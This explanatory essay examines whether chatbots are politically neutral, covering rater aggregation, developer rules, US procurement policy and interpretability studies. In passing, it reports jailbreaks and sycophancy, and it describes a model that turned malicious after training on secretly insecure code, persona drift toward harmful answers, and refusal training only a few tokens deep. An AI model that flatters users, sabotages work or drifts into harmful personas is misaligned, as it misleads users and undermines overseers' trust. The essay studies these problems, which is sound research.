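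Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 60% of the raters are left-wing and everyone is honest, the balanced answer wins. If 40% of those left-wing raters reverse their votes between the balanced answer and the right-wing one, the left-wing answer wins. The tactic can backfire, because the right-wing answer wins if all the left-wing raters do this. Paid raters have little reason to vote tactically, but an organised group of users who rate a chatbot's replies might.

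Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a spread of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread indicates disagreement that the model's inputs do not explain. The developer can then train the chatbot on a value near the bottom of the spread, roughly the score an unsympathetic rater would give.

They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Half of their training comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful reply for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. The better of two models that used the bottom hundredth of the spread preferred it for 13%, and recognised helpful answers nearly as well as the ordinary model.

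The same method would favour balance in the gun control example, although the experiment did not involve politics. Even with 80% left-wing raters, the lowest value is −2 for the left answer and 1 for the balanced answer. The chatbot would then be balanced because the developer chose to protect the minority, even though most raters preferred a partisan answer.

### The rules that developers write

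Developers can also write rules for the answers they want instead of relying on raters. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the section "Seek the truth together" explains what the default of objectivity requires. On a contested topic, the model should describe the significant views fairly, make clear how much support each one has, and give a well-supported theory more space than a fringe one. The rules do not require balance about clear violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery.

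Anthropic's rules focus more on how each side would see the answer. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. It also wants Claude to use neutral terms rather than loaded ones where possible, and to make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks.

Some of the traits in Anthropic's character training are hard to reconcile with these aims. One rules out rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as propaganda, yet Anthropic's evaluation includes requests for persuasive political essays, so someone has to decide when help with an argument becomes propaganda. Under another, Claude should present objective data without pushing people to challenge their perspectives or suggesting that they change their minds. A model with this trait could give users all the evidence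 against a false belief without telling them that it is false. Anthropic calls character training experimental and regularly revises the traits.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains Claude's reticence by comparing Claude to professionals who serve the public and usually keep their politics to themselves. It also raises the concern that a model that nudged all its users toward its own views could affect society far more than any one person could. Businesses that build on Claude can change this default, for example to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

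A written trait affects the model's weights only if the developer turns it into training data or a reward. Anthropic described one way of doing this in a 2024 post about Claude's character:

1. Claude writes a variety of user messages that are relevant to a trait.
2. Claude reads the list of traits and writes several replies to each message.
3. Claude ranks its own replies by how well they fit the traits.
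4. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude.

After enough training, Claude should show the trait without having the list in front of it.

This can favor balanced replies much more strongly than human ratings do. If the grader prefers the balanced reply in 97% of comparisons, the reward model gives that reply a lead of about 3.5, compared with 0.45 from the evenly split raters. The politics of the human raters also no longer matters. Models may also be more consistent graders than people. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judge whether pairs of replies were even-handed, the two models agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

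But consistent graders can share the same mistake. The grader is a language model, and any lean it has will affect which replies it counts as balanced. It also grades only the text of a reply. Grading a model on being impossible to identify as liberal or conservative therefore rewards replies that appear neutral to the grader, even if the model would behave differently in situations that the training messages did not cover.

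### The US government as a customer

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, but does not regulate what companies sell to the public. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for these judgements or can readily see them.

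The truth-seeking principle combines evidence-following with calibration, and the other principle is a form of neutrality. Neither includes a rule for cases where they conflict. The ban on partisan judgements covers only what developers do intentionally, so a lean that a model picked up from its training text would not clearly violate it.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies must apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on both principles, except those for national security systems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

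The minimum requirements are light. A vendor has to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics, and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can, and he does not set a test that every model must pass.

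The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was instructing its buyers to include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

People disagree about whether companies have moved toward neutrality or toward what the administration wants. The order gives critics grounds for suspicion, because its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it names no right-wing dogma. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged the large AI companies to resist it. The timing also looks suspicious, because OpenAI published its work on political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic its even-handedness evaluation in November, both within four months of the order.

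The companies' rules are older than the order, however. Anthropic has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024 and reported assessments of political bias since February 2025. OpenAI already asked for an objective point of view in its first Model Spec, from May 2024. The order may still have influenced how prominently companies advertise their neutrality or how they settle borderline cases. The complaints channel could also matter, because its users will be government staff, whose complaints may reflect the politics of whoever is in power.

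Cases where the evidence contradicts the government are the most informative. In January 2026, an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and federal officials said that she had tried to run him over. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to analyse the footage. According to Matthews in *Pro-social media*, Grok answered that she had not tried to run him over and that lethal force was not justified. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 gave similar answers to the same questions, with perhaps a few more caveats. This is a single case, but it is evidence against the idea that chatbots have learned to repeat the official account.

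### Why selling to everyone might reward accuracy

Matthews sees the Grok episode as an example of a broader tendency. He distinguishes media that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make them converge, such as network television. He expects chatbots to make views converge, partly because developers pretrain them on very similar bodies of text. Unlike a social media feed, which gives each person different content, a chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it instructions or context. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study which found that people use ChatGPT to ask about something roughly half the time, which means many people will see these similar answers.

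The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument in his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Matthews quotes his slogan: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams argues that social media companies profit from attention, and alarming or divisive posts attract a lot of it, while AI companies compete to provide accurate and useful answers. Chatbots are also polite, and they can take a sceptical user through complicated evidence and address their particular doubts, which no mass medium has been able to do.

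Users on all sides need reliable answers, and visible bias damages a company's reputation, according to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, an unsigned summary of the essay. Whatever their politics, lawyers, engineers and nurses lose money or worse if a chatbot is wrong. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) likewise argues that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information.

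It is less clear that a chatbot with a political lean would do worse in the market. Suppose three equally good chatbots split 50 million left-wing users and 50 million right-wing users equally. If one starts to lean left and loses all of its right-wing users, about 17 million people, it breaks even by attracting half of the other two chatbots' 33 million left-wing users. Leaning is therefore profitable if enough people choose a chatbot for its politics, but not if most choose one for help with work. Sales to businesses strengthen the case for neutrality, because one contract may cover thousands of employees with different politics.

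The history of American television partly supports this reasoning. For decades, three networks dominated the news, and in the mid-1960s about 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of their newscasts. Each network wanted the widest possible audience, which discouraged it from broadcasting unusual opinions. Cable later made it cheaper to start a channel, and Fox News and MSNBC built audiences by catering to particular political views. If cheap chatbots become as plentiful as cable channels, some of their makers may do the same. The comparison is imperfect because the market was not the only thing keeping the networks near the centre. Until 1987, federal rules also required broadcasters to cover controversial issues fairly.

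According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and admits that it rests mostly on his own experience of using chatbots. He also expects only a marginal effect on public opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that John Burn-Murdoch's analysis of survey data in the Financial Times offers some further support.

### Flattery, owners and expert opinion

Sycophancy is the most direct problem for the commercial argument. Williams contrasts chatbots with products built to hold attention, but developers train chatbots partly on ratings, and many users like being told they are right. A chatbot might be accurate enough on average to earn its company a reputation for accuracy, while still agreeing with individual customers to keep them happy. Similarly, in the gun control example, balanced answers do best when the company pools everyone's ratings, but partisan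 answers do best when it can tailor its replies.

Matthews says sycophancy troubles him more than any other objection. He suspects that serious cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the cost of compensating people who are harmed will push companies to fix the problem, but he admits he does not know this. Lawsuits are also a much better remedy for dangerous delusions than for mild political flattery, which rarely causes the kind of harm people sue over.

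A model's owner may also interfere with its answers. Matthews is impressed that Grok, which Musk's company trained, does not share Musk's politics. But Grok also once called itself "MechaHitler", and its developers have repeatedly adjusted it, so its independence in one case does not guarantee independence in the next. Centralisation makes such interference easier, because changing one system prompt can affect millions of conversations at once. Commercial pressure limits this interference only if customers notice the change and care enough to leave.

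Convergence among chatbots is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Four chatbots may agree about a video because they have all recognised what it shows. But if developers trained them on much the same text, they may also have absorbed the same mistakes, so their agreement counts for less than that of four independent witnesses. The Minneapolis case concerned an event that cameras had recorded. Agreement about such an event does not show that chatbots would also agree on a dispute about values, or that their shared view of one would be neutral.

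Williams's conclusion is more about expert opinion than neutrality. He argues that chatbots move people away from populist narratives and toward expert consensus, which a populist would reasonably call a political lean. Hanania (2026), in *Will AI kill off populism?*, welcomes the same effect and describes chatbots as tilted toward sources that elites find credible. He adds that the American right is the side that most needs to get back in touch with reality. If he is correct, an accurate chatbot would contradict one party more often than the other, and a company that wants to please both parties would have a reason to make it less accurate.

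Williams accepts that experts are often biased or mistaken, and warns of the dangers of everyone relying on the same sources. The market can correct such errors when customers can check the answers. An accountant soon discovers that a chatbot has given her the wrong tax rule. But a voter who asks about the causes of a distant war may never find out that the answer was wrong, so he judges the chatbot by whether it sounds credible. On such questions, companies have more reason to match respectable opinion than to find the truth.

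The television networks made this mistake. They relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, and Matthews argues in Vox that the resulting consensus helped the government fight the Vietnam War on the basis of lies. He gives another example from 1961, when CBS fired reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in Alabama. A few years later, public opinion had changed, and a reporter could say the same things without trouble. A chatbot trained to satisfy the audience of 1961 might well have given both sides of the argument over segregation.

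## The case that the neutrality is a learned surface

Raters, rule-writers and customers judge the text a chatbot produces. They do not see what happens inside the model, so training could satisfy all of them and still leave strong partisan tendencies in place. Sceptics think this is roughly what has happened. Their most direct evidence comes from two studies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024.

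### A partisan direction inside the model

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, began with the tuned version of the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Tam recorded these internal states for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At each layer, she then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives every number a weight and adds up the results, to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. If **h** is the internal state and **ω** is the list of weights, the partisan score is

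**h** · **ω** = *h*₁*ω*₁ + *h*₂*ω*₂ + … + *h*₄₀₉₆*ω*₄₀₉₆,

and a higher score means more Republican. The weights also define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far the internal state lies along it.

At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, but she also reports that the two parties' average scores were almost two standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly. The model therefore seems to hold more information about party than it uses in its answers.

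A probe can show that information is present, but not that it affects what the model writes. To test for an effect, Tam used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's internal state as it generates text. She steered the model on 150 prompts about disputed issues. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, but when steered right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed this view to a Republican congressman, in words she could not trace to him.

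Some of her other examples are less consistent. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, the push to the right produced a defence of the idea's legality, and the push to the left produced an invented warning against it attributed to Barack Obama. Both pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. The direction clearly affects political content, but it doesn't always move answers the expected way along a left-right scale.

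### The same model before and after tuning

In a follow-up study in June 2026, she compared the tuned model with its base model on 84 prompts, most of them political and some about everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The tuned model's internal state varied much less along the partisan direction from one prompt to the next. The spread of its partisan scores was about 0.40, compared with 1.75 in the base model.

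One direction can combine many narrower ideas. To separate them, she used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. Her dictionary had 32,768 entries, called features, and at most 64 could be active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature responds to attacks on the Biden administration, and another to progressive messages about voting rights.

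In the tuned model, the five features most closely tied to policy were inactive on all 84 prompts. The tuned model used only 244 different features, compared with 706 in the base model. Its average score was slightly Republican, at 0.169, but about two-thirds of this was a constant that the autoencoder had picked up from congressional tweets in general. The feature that added most to the score responds to numbered points, citations and formal language. Republicans wrote most of the tweets that activate it strongly, so a formal style raises the partisan score even when the content is neutral.

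She then steered both models along single features, using 12 prompts. When steered toward anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model continued "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", while the tuned model continued it with "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion within the federal workforce". When steered toward progressive advocacy, the base model called the programmes a moral imperative, while the tuned model again described their purpose, though with more emphasis on historical barriers.

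She concludes that the tuned model is functionally neutral but not structurally neutral, meaning that its output is balanced but its internal representations contain partisan structure that something could activate. On her account, tuning leaves this structure intact but stops it from affecting the text. She calls the resulting neutrality a mask and suspects that it could break down as the model infers more about a user's politics.

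### Does surviving structure make the neutrality a mask?

At least two of the five policy features were rarely active even before tuning, so their inactivity afterward is a smaller change than it sounds. In the base model, the anti-Biden feature was active on one of the 84 prompts, which mentioned the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A feature that Tam associates with social justice was active on six, including prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam's earlier study showed that features with the same numbers and themes do become active in the tuned model when it is given partisan tweets, so tuning left them working but the 84 prompts didn't activate them.

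The probe also came from the tuned model, so it may fit the base model less well. Some of the wide spread in the base model's scores could then reflect differences between prompts that are unrelated to party. Training a separate probe on each model and comparing how well the two probes separate the parties could rule this out.

Neither study specifies whether the prompts were in chat format. If the tuned model's prompts were, they would all have ended with the same chat markers. Internal states measured at those markers might resemble each other regardless of the prompt's subject, which would reduce the spread of scores and the number of active features. Prompt format can have a large effect, as it did on the overconfidence of post-trained models.

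Another result follows from arithmetic. Steering along a feature moved the partisan scores of both models by exactly the same amount, and she takes this as evidence that the tuned model's representations still respond to the push even though its text does not. But if **d** is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push, the new score is

(**h** + α**d**) · **ω** = **h** · **ω** + α(**d** · **ω**).

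The change, α(**d** · **ω**), does not depend on **h**, so it would be the same in a model with random weights. The difference between the two models' texts is a finding, but the equal shifts in their scores are not further evidence for it.

Structural neutrality is also an odd goal for a chatbot, because a model needs some representation of partisanship to summarise a dispute fairly or detect loaded terms in a question. Having that representation is no more a sign of bias than a court interpreter's knowledge of both parties' languages. If tuning had erased the partisan direction, the model would have become worse at neutrality as Anthropic and Stray define it. We would therefore expect the direction to survive whether the neutrality is deep or shallow.

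The base model wrote conservative or progressive text depending on which way it was pushed along the partisan direction. This shows an ability to write for either side rather than allegiance to a party, whereas the mask metaphor suggests a fixed political view behind the neutral answers. The model may also have a lean. Even after removing the partisan component from the internal state, Tam found left-leaning framings in some answers, but a conservative framing in at least one other. She suggests that any lean might be distributed across the model's weights, where her method would not find it.

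The single-feature experiment could even be evidence that the neutrality is deep, because the tuned model kept producing measured text when she pushed it toward partisan rhetoric. If a man stays fair while someone shouts slogans in his ear, most people would call him firmly fair, and they would need a further reason to call his fairness superficial.

That further reason would have to come from the earlier study, in which pushing along the whole direction did change the tuned model's answers. The difference between the studies may be one of strength. In the later study, the strongest push along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while a push of the same nominal strength along the whole direction moved it by 12. Tuning may have increased the push needed to change the model's answers without making them impossible to change. "Severed" would then be the wrong word, because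 a push along the whole direction could not affect the text if the path no longer existed.

Format may also be part of the explanation. Many of the steered texts in the earlier study read like web pages rather than chatbot replies. One begins with a columnist's byline, another describes an episode of a political radio show, and a third resembles the back cover of a book. The model may have been continuing documents instead of answering a user. If so, the two studies suggest that the neutrality is strong in conversation but weak outside it, which is close to what "learned surface" means in this debate. Applying the same steering with and without the chat format would show whether this is right.

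All this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Even its functional neutrality is limited. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, the tuned version gave neutral responses only 11.4% of the time, up from zero for the base model.

### Training that changes mainly the first few words

Studies of other behaviours make the sceptics' case more plausible. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Supporters point out that a few examples, or a well-written prompt, can make a base model behave much like a finished assistant.

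*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague for anyone to test the hypothesis. It proposes a measure based on the length of the program someone would have to add to a model to reach a given level of performance. For two recent open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, pretraining had already made strong performance reachable, and post-training made the necessary program much shorter. The same could be true of neutrality. A base model may already be able to write a fair summary when given an elaborate prompt. Tuning would then make the fair summary the default, which is a large change for users even if the model has learned nothing new about politics.

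The best-known evidence of shallowness concerns refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of tuned models and their base models at each position in an answer to a harmful request. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer. The paper also found that a base model usually completes a refusal if its answer starts with the opening words of one, because such texts normally continue that way. Training can therefore produce a refusal by changing little more than how the answer begins.

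Log loss helps to explain why training stops there. When the model assigns probability *p* to the correct next token, the push that training applies to that token's score is 1 − *p*. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the next word may have a probability of 0.99, and the push shrinks to 0.01. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this happens whatever the alignment objective, because a model that has begun to refuse will almost always continue. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes mathematically how such local changes can alter a model's overall behaviour.

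A balanced answer could arise the same way. Tuning might teach a model to open by saying that an issue is complex and that people disagree about it. The model could then produce most of the rest from its knowledge of ordinary writing, since a survey of views usually follows such an opening. Researchers could check this by comparing base and tuned models word by word through long political answers. But the comparison with refusals is imperfect. A refusal needs only a sentence or two, while a balanced essay involves many later choices that training can correct, such as which arguments to include and how much space to give each side.

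The 2024 findings also come from older models, such as Llama 2, and shallowness depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues deepened the effect by including examples in which an answer starts badly and then recovers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers almost three times as strongly. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a method based on the model's own reasoning changes its predictions throughout the answer on safety questions but hardly changes them on general ones. Large developers disclose little about their methods, so the older results may not describe their current chatbots.

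A model may also detect more than its behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of detecting harmful content became clearer as a harmful answer went on. These signs were much easier to read at the markers that open the assistant's turn than in the text of the answer, so the chat format matters a great deal here too.

### Bypassing a tendency without removing it

Tam sees a parallel in work on toxic language, though it holds only in part. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model even at the time, less abusive, and its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Training barely changed the parts of the network they had already identified as promoting abusive words, but many tiny changes elsewhere made those parts less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had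 bypassed the toxic tendencies without removing them.

But *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later tested several models and found that reduced activity in such neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the improvement came from changes spread over the rest of the network. Toxicity also differs from partisanship in that a developer might be happy for a model to lose much of its ability to write abuse, whereas a model that could no longer write conservative or progressive arguments would be no use for explaining them.

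Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tests more generally whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model uses it, comparing six base models with their post-trained versions. In one main task, the models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes of the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers somewhat worse on average. In the other main task, the models judged whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. The probes were perfect or nearly so in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

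Both results fit Tam's general picture, in which tuning mostly changes how a model gets from its representations to an answer. But the second result makes it hard to see why that step should be less real than the representations. The base models represented whether the negated statements were true, but their answers didn't reflect this until after training. It would be odd to call the truthful answers a mask just because the information was already there.

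Laubrock also found that the changes extended beyond the final layers. For the authorship task, he compared checkpoints from successive stages of training in two models and traced the change to weights in the early layers. For negated statements, the weights responsible were in the middle layers. A change in how a model uses information can therefore involve early and middle layers, even if it leaves most of the information intact.

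His last experiment, which is less reassuring, added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to otherwise identical training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. A small amount of training had determined which way the model judged, and it judged the same way on texts where that was wrong. If developers teach balance mainly through familiar controversies, a model could likewise apply the habit to unfamiliar ones in ways they did not intend, for example by giving two sides to a question that has only one good answer.

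### The assistant as one character among many

Another explanation of these results starts from a base model's ability to write in almost anyone's voice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users mostly interact with this character.

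The idea explains some odd results. A model trained to write insecure code when users ask for ordinary help may also express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues reason that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become malicious in other conversations, because writing the code is then just following instructions.

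The same mechanism could extend neutrality beyond the subjects in the rules that produced it. A character who is scrupulously fair about abortion and gun control is probably something like a civil servant or a moderator, who would also be fair about a local planning dispute. If so, developers don't need to list every controversy. But any training that makes the Assistant resemble a campaigner could also damage its neutrality on subjects that the training didn't cover.

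Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed the models to play 275 roles, from editor to pirate, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They averaged the internal states for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from theatrical or fantastical roles to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the default Assistant was close to the consultant and reviewer end.

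The Assistant's default state was close to "moderate" in Gemma, "moderator" in Qwen and "diplomatic" in Llama. "Zealot" was among the most distant roles in Gemma and Llama. These labels describe manner more than political opinion, and a diplomatic person can be a committed partisan. But they suggest that the models represent even-handedness as part of a wider character rather than as a separate rule for political questions.

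Steering toward the Assistant end strengthened the models' helpful and harmless behaviour, and steering away made them more willing to identify as someone else. The axis therefore has a causal role, which is the fifth test for a disposition, though Lu and colleagues did not test whether it also controls political balance. Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When they ran the Assistant's and other characters' texts through the Gemma base model, the main directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model. In base models, the axis also promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

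Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. In some conversations, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature, the model's internal state drifted away from the Assistant and its answers became harmful or bizarre. Keeping the state within its normal range along the axis reduced these responses without making the models less capable. If a model easily drifts out of a neutral character, its neutrality is unreliable.

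### Can a character have a real disposition?

A sceptic could compare the model to an actor who plays an impartial judge but has opinions of his own, which may show once the play is over. Whether the comparison works depends on what, if anything, is behind the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In one, the underlying model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In the other, it resembles a simulation engine that works out what the Assistant would do and has no purposes of its own. They are unsure how far either picture is true.

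On the second view, there is no one behind the character who holds different political opinions. The model can produce a zealot, as a novelist can, but the opinions belong to the zealot. On the first view, there might be hidden aims, but the studies of Llama give no reason to think they are partisan, because finding a direction that separates two parties does not show a hidden aim to help one of them win.

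A character's trait can be a disposition, because the definition does not depend on whether the trait belongs to a character or to something more fundamental. Dispositions often appear only under certain conditions. Salt in a jar is soluble, though it dissolves only when it is put in water. The Assistant's neutrality may similarly be a real tendency that appears only when the model is answering as the Assistant.

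Whether a chatbot as a whole is neutral then depends on both how even-handed the Assistant is and how reliably the model stays in character. A model could play a perfectly fair Assistant but drop the character after a few strange messages, or it could always stay in character as an Assistant that leans slightly left on every question. A model that writes a one-sided speech for a debating club is still in character, because a fair-minded assistant can help with such a speech. But if a user asks for a fair summary and gets a one-sided speech, either the model has stopped playing the Assistant or the Assistant is less neutral than it seemed.

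## The case that following the evidence and staying neutral conflict

Even a model that never dropped the Assistant character would sometimes have to choose between neutrality and the evidence, because in some disputes the facts favour one party. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) goes much further, arguing that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, and that researchers who treat this lean as a defect are in effect arguing against safety training.

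### Why honest and harmless models might lean left

Hagendorff's argument has four main premises:

1. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. In practice, "harmless" means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are mainly concerns of the left.
3. In practice, "honest" means agreeing with the best evidence or with expert consensus, which the far right rejects more often, for example on climate change and vaccines.
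4. Developers' rules leave out values that conservatives add to harm and fairness, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.

If all four are true, a model that meets its developer's aims will agree with the left more often than with the right, and removing that lean would make it less honest or less harmless.

The first premise is true but incomplete, because developers also train for other things. One trait Anthropic trains for is answering in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. Hagendorff thinks real neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm, but a teacher who explains both sides of the abortion debate to a class is not indifferent to harm. Similarly, a model can refuse to write racial abuse and still describe both sides of the dispute over affirmative action fairly.

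The second premise depends on who decides what counts as harm. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help a poisoner. But on abortion, one side thinks the procedure kills someone and the other thinks a ban injures women, so an instruction to avoid harm favours neither side until somebody chooses which harms to count. Stray also calls "harmless" a nebulous term. He accepts that AI systems can't be free of values, and wants them to be neutral in how they handle competing demands from people with different values.

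Hagendorff supports his view of the left with research on personality and government. He cites studies in which people on the left score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and others that link left-led governments to lower military spending, less inequality and longer lives. These findings are averages, and they are weak evidence about models. Open-minded people may tend to favour a policy, but training a model to be open-minded does not teach it to favour that policy. He also reports that liberals are more comfortable with nuance and ambiguity, which weakens his argument because that trait would make a model more likely to set out several views. His comparison of governments leaves out outcomes that conservatives would want to include, such as economic growth and personal liberty.

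His fourth premise is better supported, since the large developers do not tell their models to honour tradition or authority. But developers chose this, and they could change it without giving up honesty.

The available measurements don't support the word "must" either. In a study reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Democrats and Republicans on average perceived no significant slant in the answers of models from Google and DeepSeek, although Google, at least, trains for honesty and harmlessness. Models from xAI, which advertises a commitment to unbiased output, had the second-strongest perceived left slant, so the lean may still be hard to remove.

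Hagendorff admits that many studies of political bias use poor methods, but he thinks there are enough of them to show that the lean is real. The number of studies is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), for example, found that the measured lean changes depending on who seems to be asking.

### Reward models trained on true and false statements

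For the third premise, Hagendorff relies on an experiment at MIT. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truth alone would produce a political lean. They trained three Pythia base models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, as reward models that score true answers above false ones. The four datasets they used covered school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit common errors, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini.

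They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair on a single topic, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement of similar style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually larger for larger models.

The researchers checked two simple explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the training data, but this made up only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found before training. The second was wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might score right-leaning statements lower because of those words. A trigram model, which uses only short runs of words, would pick up the same pattern. It did so on the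 generated facts, so wording may explain the lean there, but on the other three datasets its scores had no clear relationship to the lean.

Hagendorff suggests that truth training favours the left because liberals accept the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health. Fulay and colleagues' results by topic only partly fit this. Adding the overall effect in their regression to the effect for each topic gives a left-wing lead of 0.23 points on labour unions, but only 0.07 on climate change. Right-leaning statements led by 0.15 on the death penalty and by 0.03 on taxation. No scientific consensus settles whether unions are good or whether the state should execute murderers, so something else must have affected these scores. Perhaps the models learned in pretraining that writers who get science right tend to share certain political opinions, and truth training then favoured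 everything such writers say.

Fulay and colleagues also scored the statements with three reward models that other groups had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three scored the left-leaning statements higher overall. The lean is therefore not limited to models trained for truth. These three differed from the Pythia models in size and training data, so the comparison can't show whether training for truth or for human preferences produces more of it. The truth-trained models are also small and old, and a reward model's scores are not a chatbot's answers. *Large Means Left* (2025) later supported the link with size, finding that larger models' answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire agreed more with left-leaning parties. None of these results shows that the left-leaning statements were more often true.

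### When the experts have a lean

Someone can reject the third premise and still accept climate science. A chatbot cannot study most questions itself, so the evidence it follows is largely the published judgement of experts, and experts have political views. In an experiment from the 1970s, Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower in the other. Left-leaning reviewers gave better reviews to the version that favoured the activists.

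If most reviewers in a field share a political outlook, its literature can lean that way even when every paper in it is careful, and a model that follows the literature will lean the same way. This is less of a worry for global warming, where the evidence comes from many independent instruments and has survived decades of checking by critics. It is more of a worry in social psychology, where a finding may rest on a few small studies that nobody had much reason to doubt.

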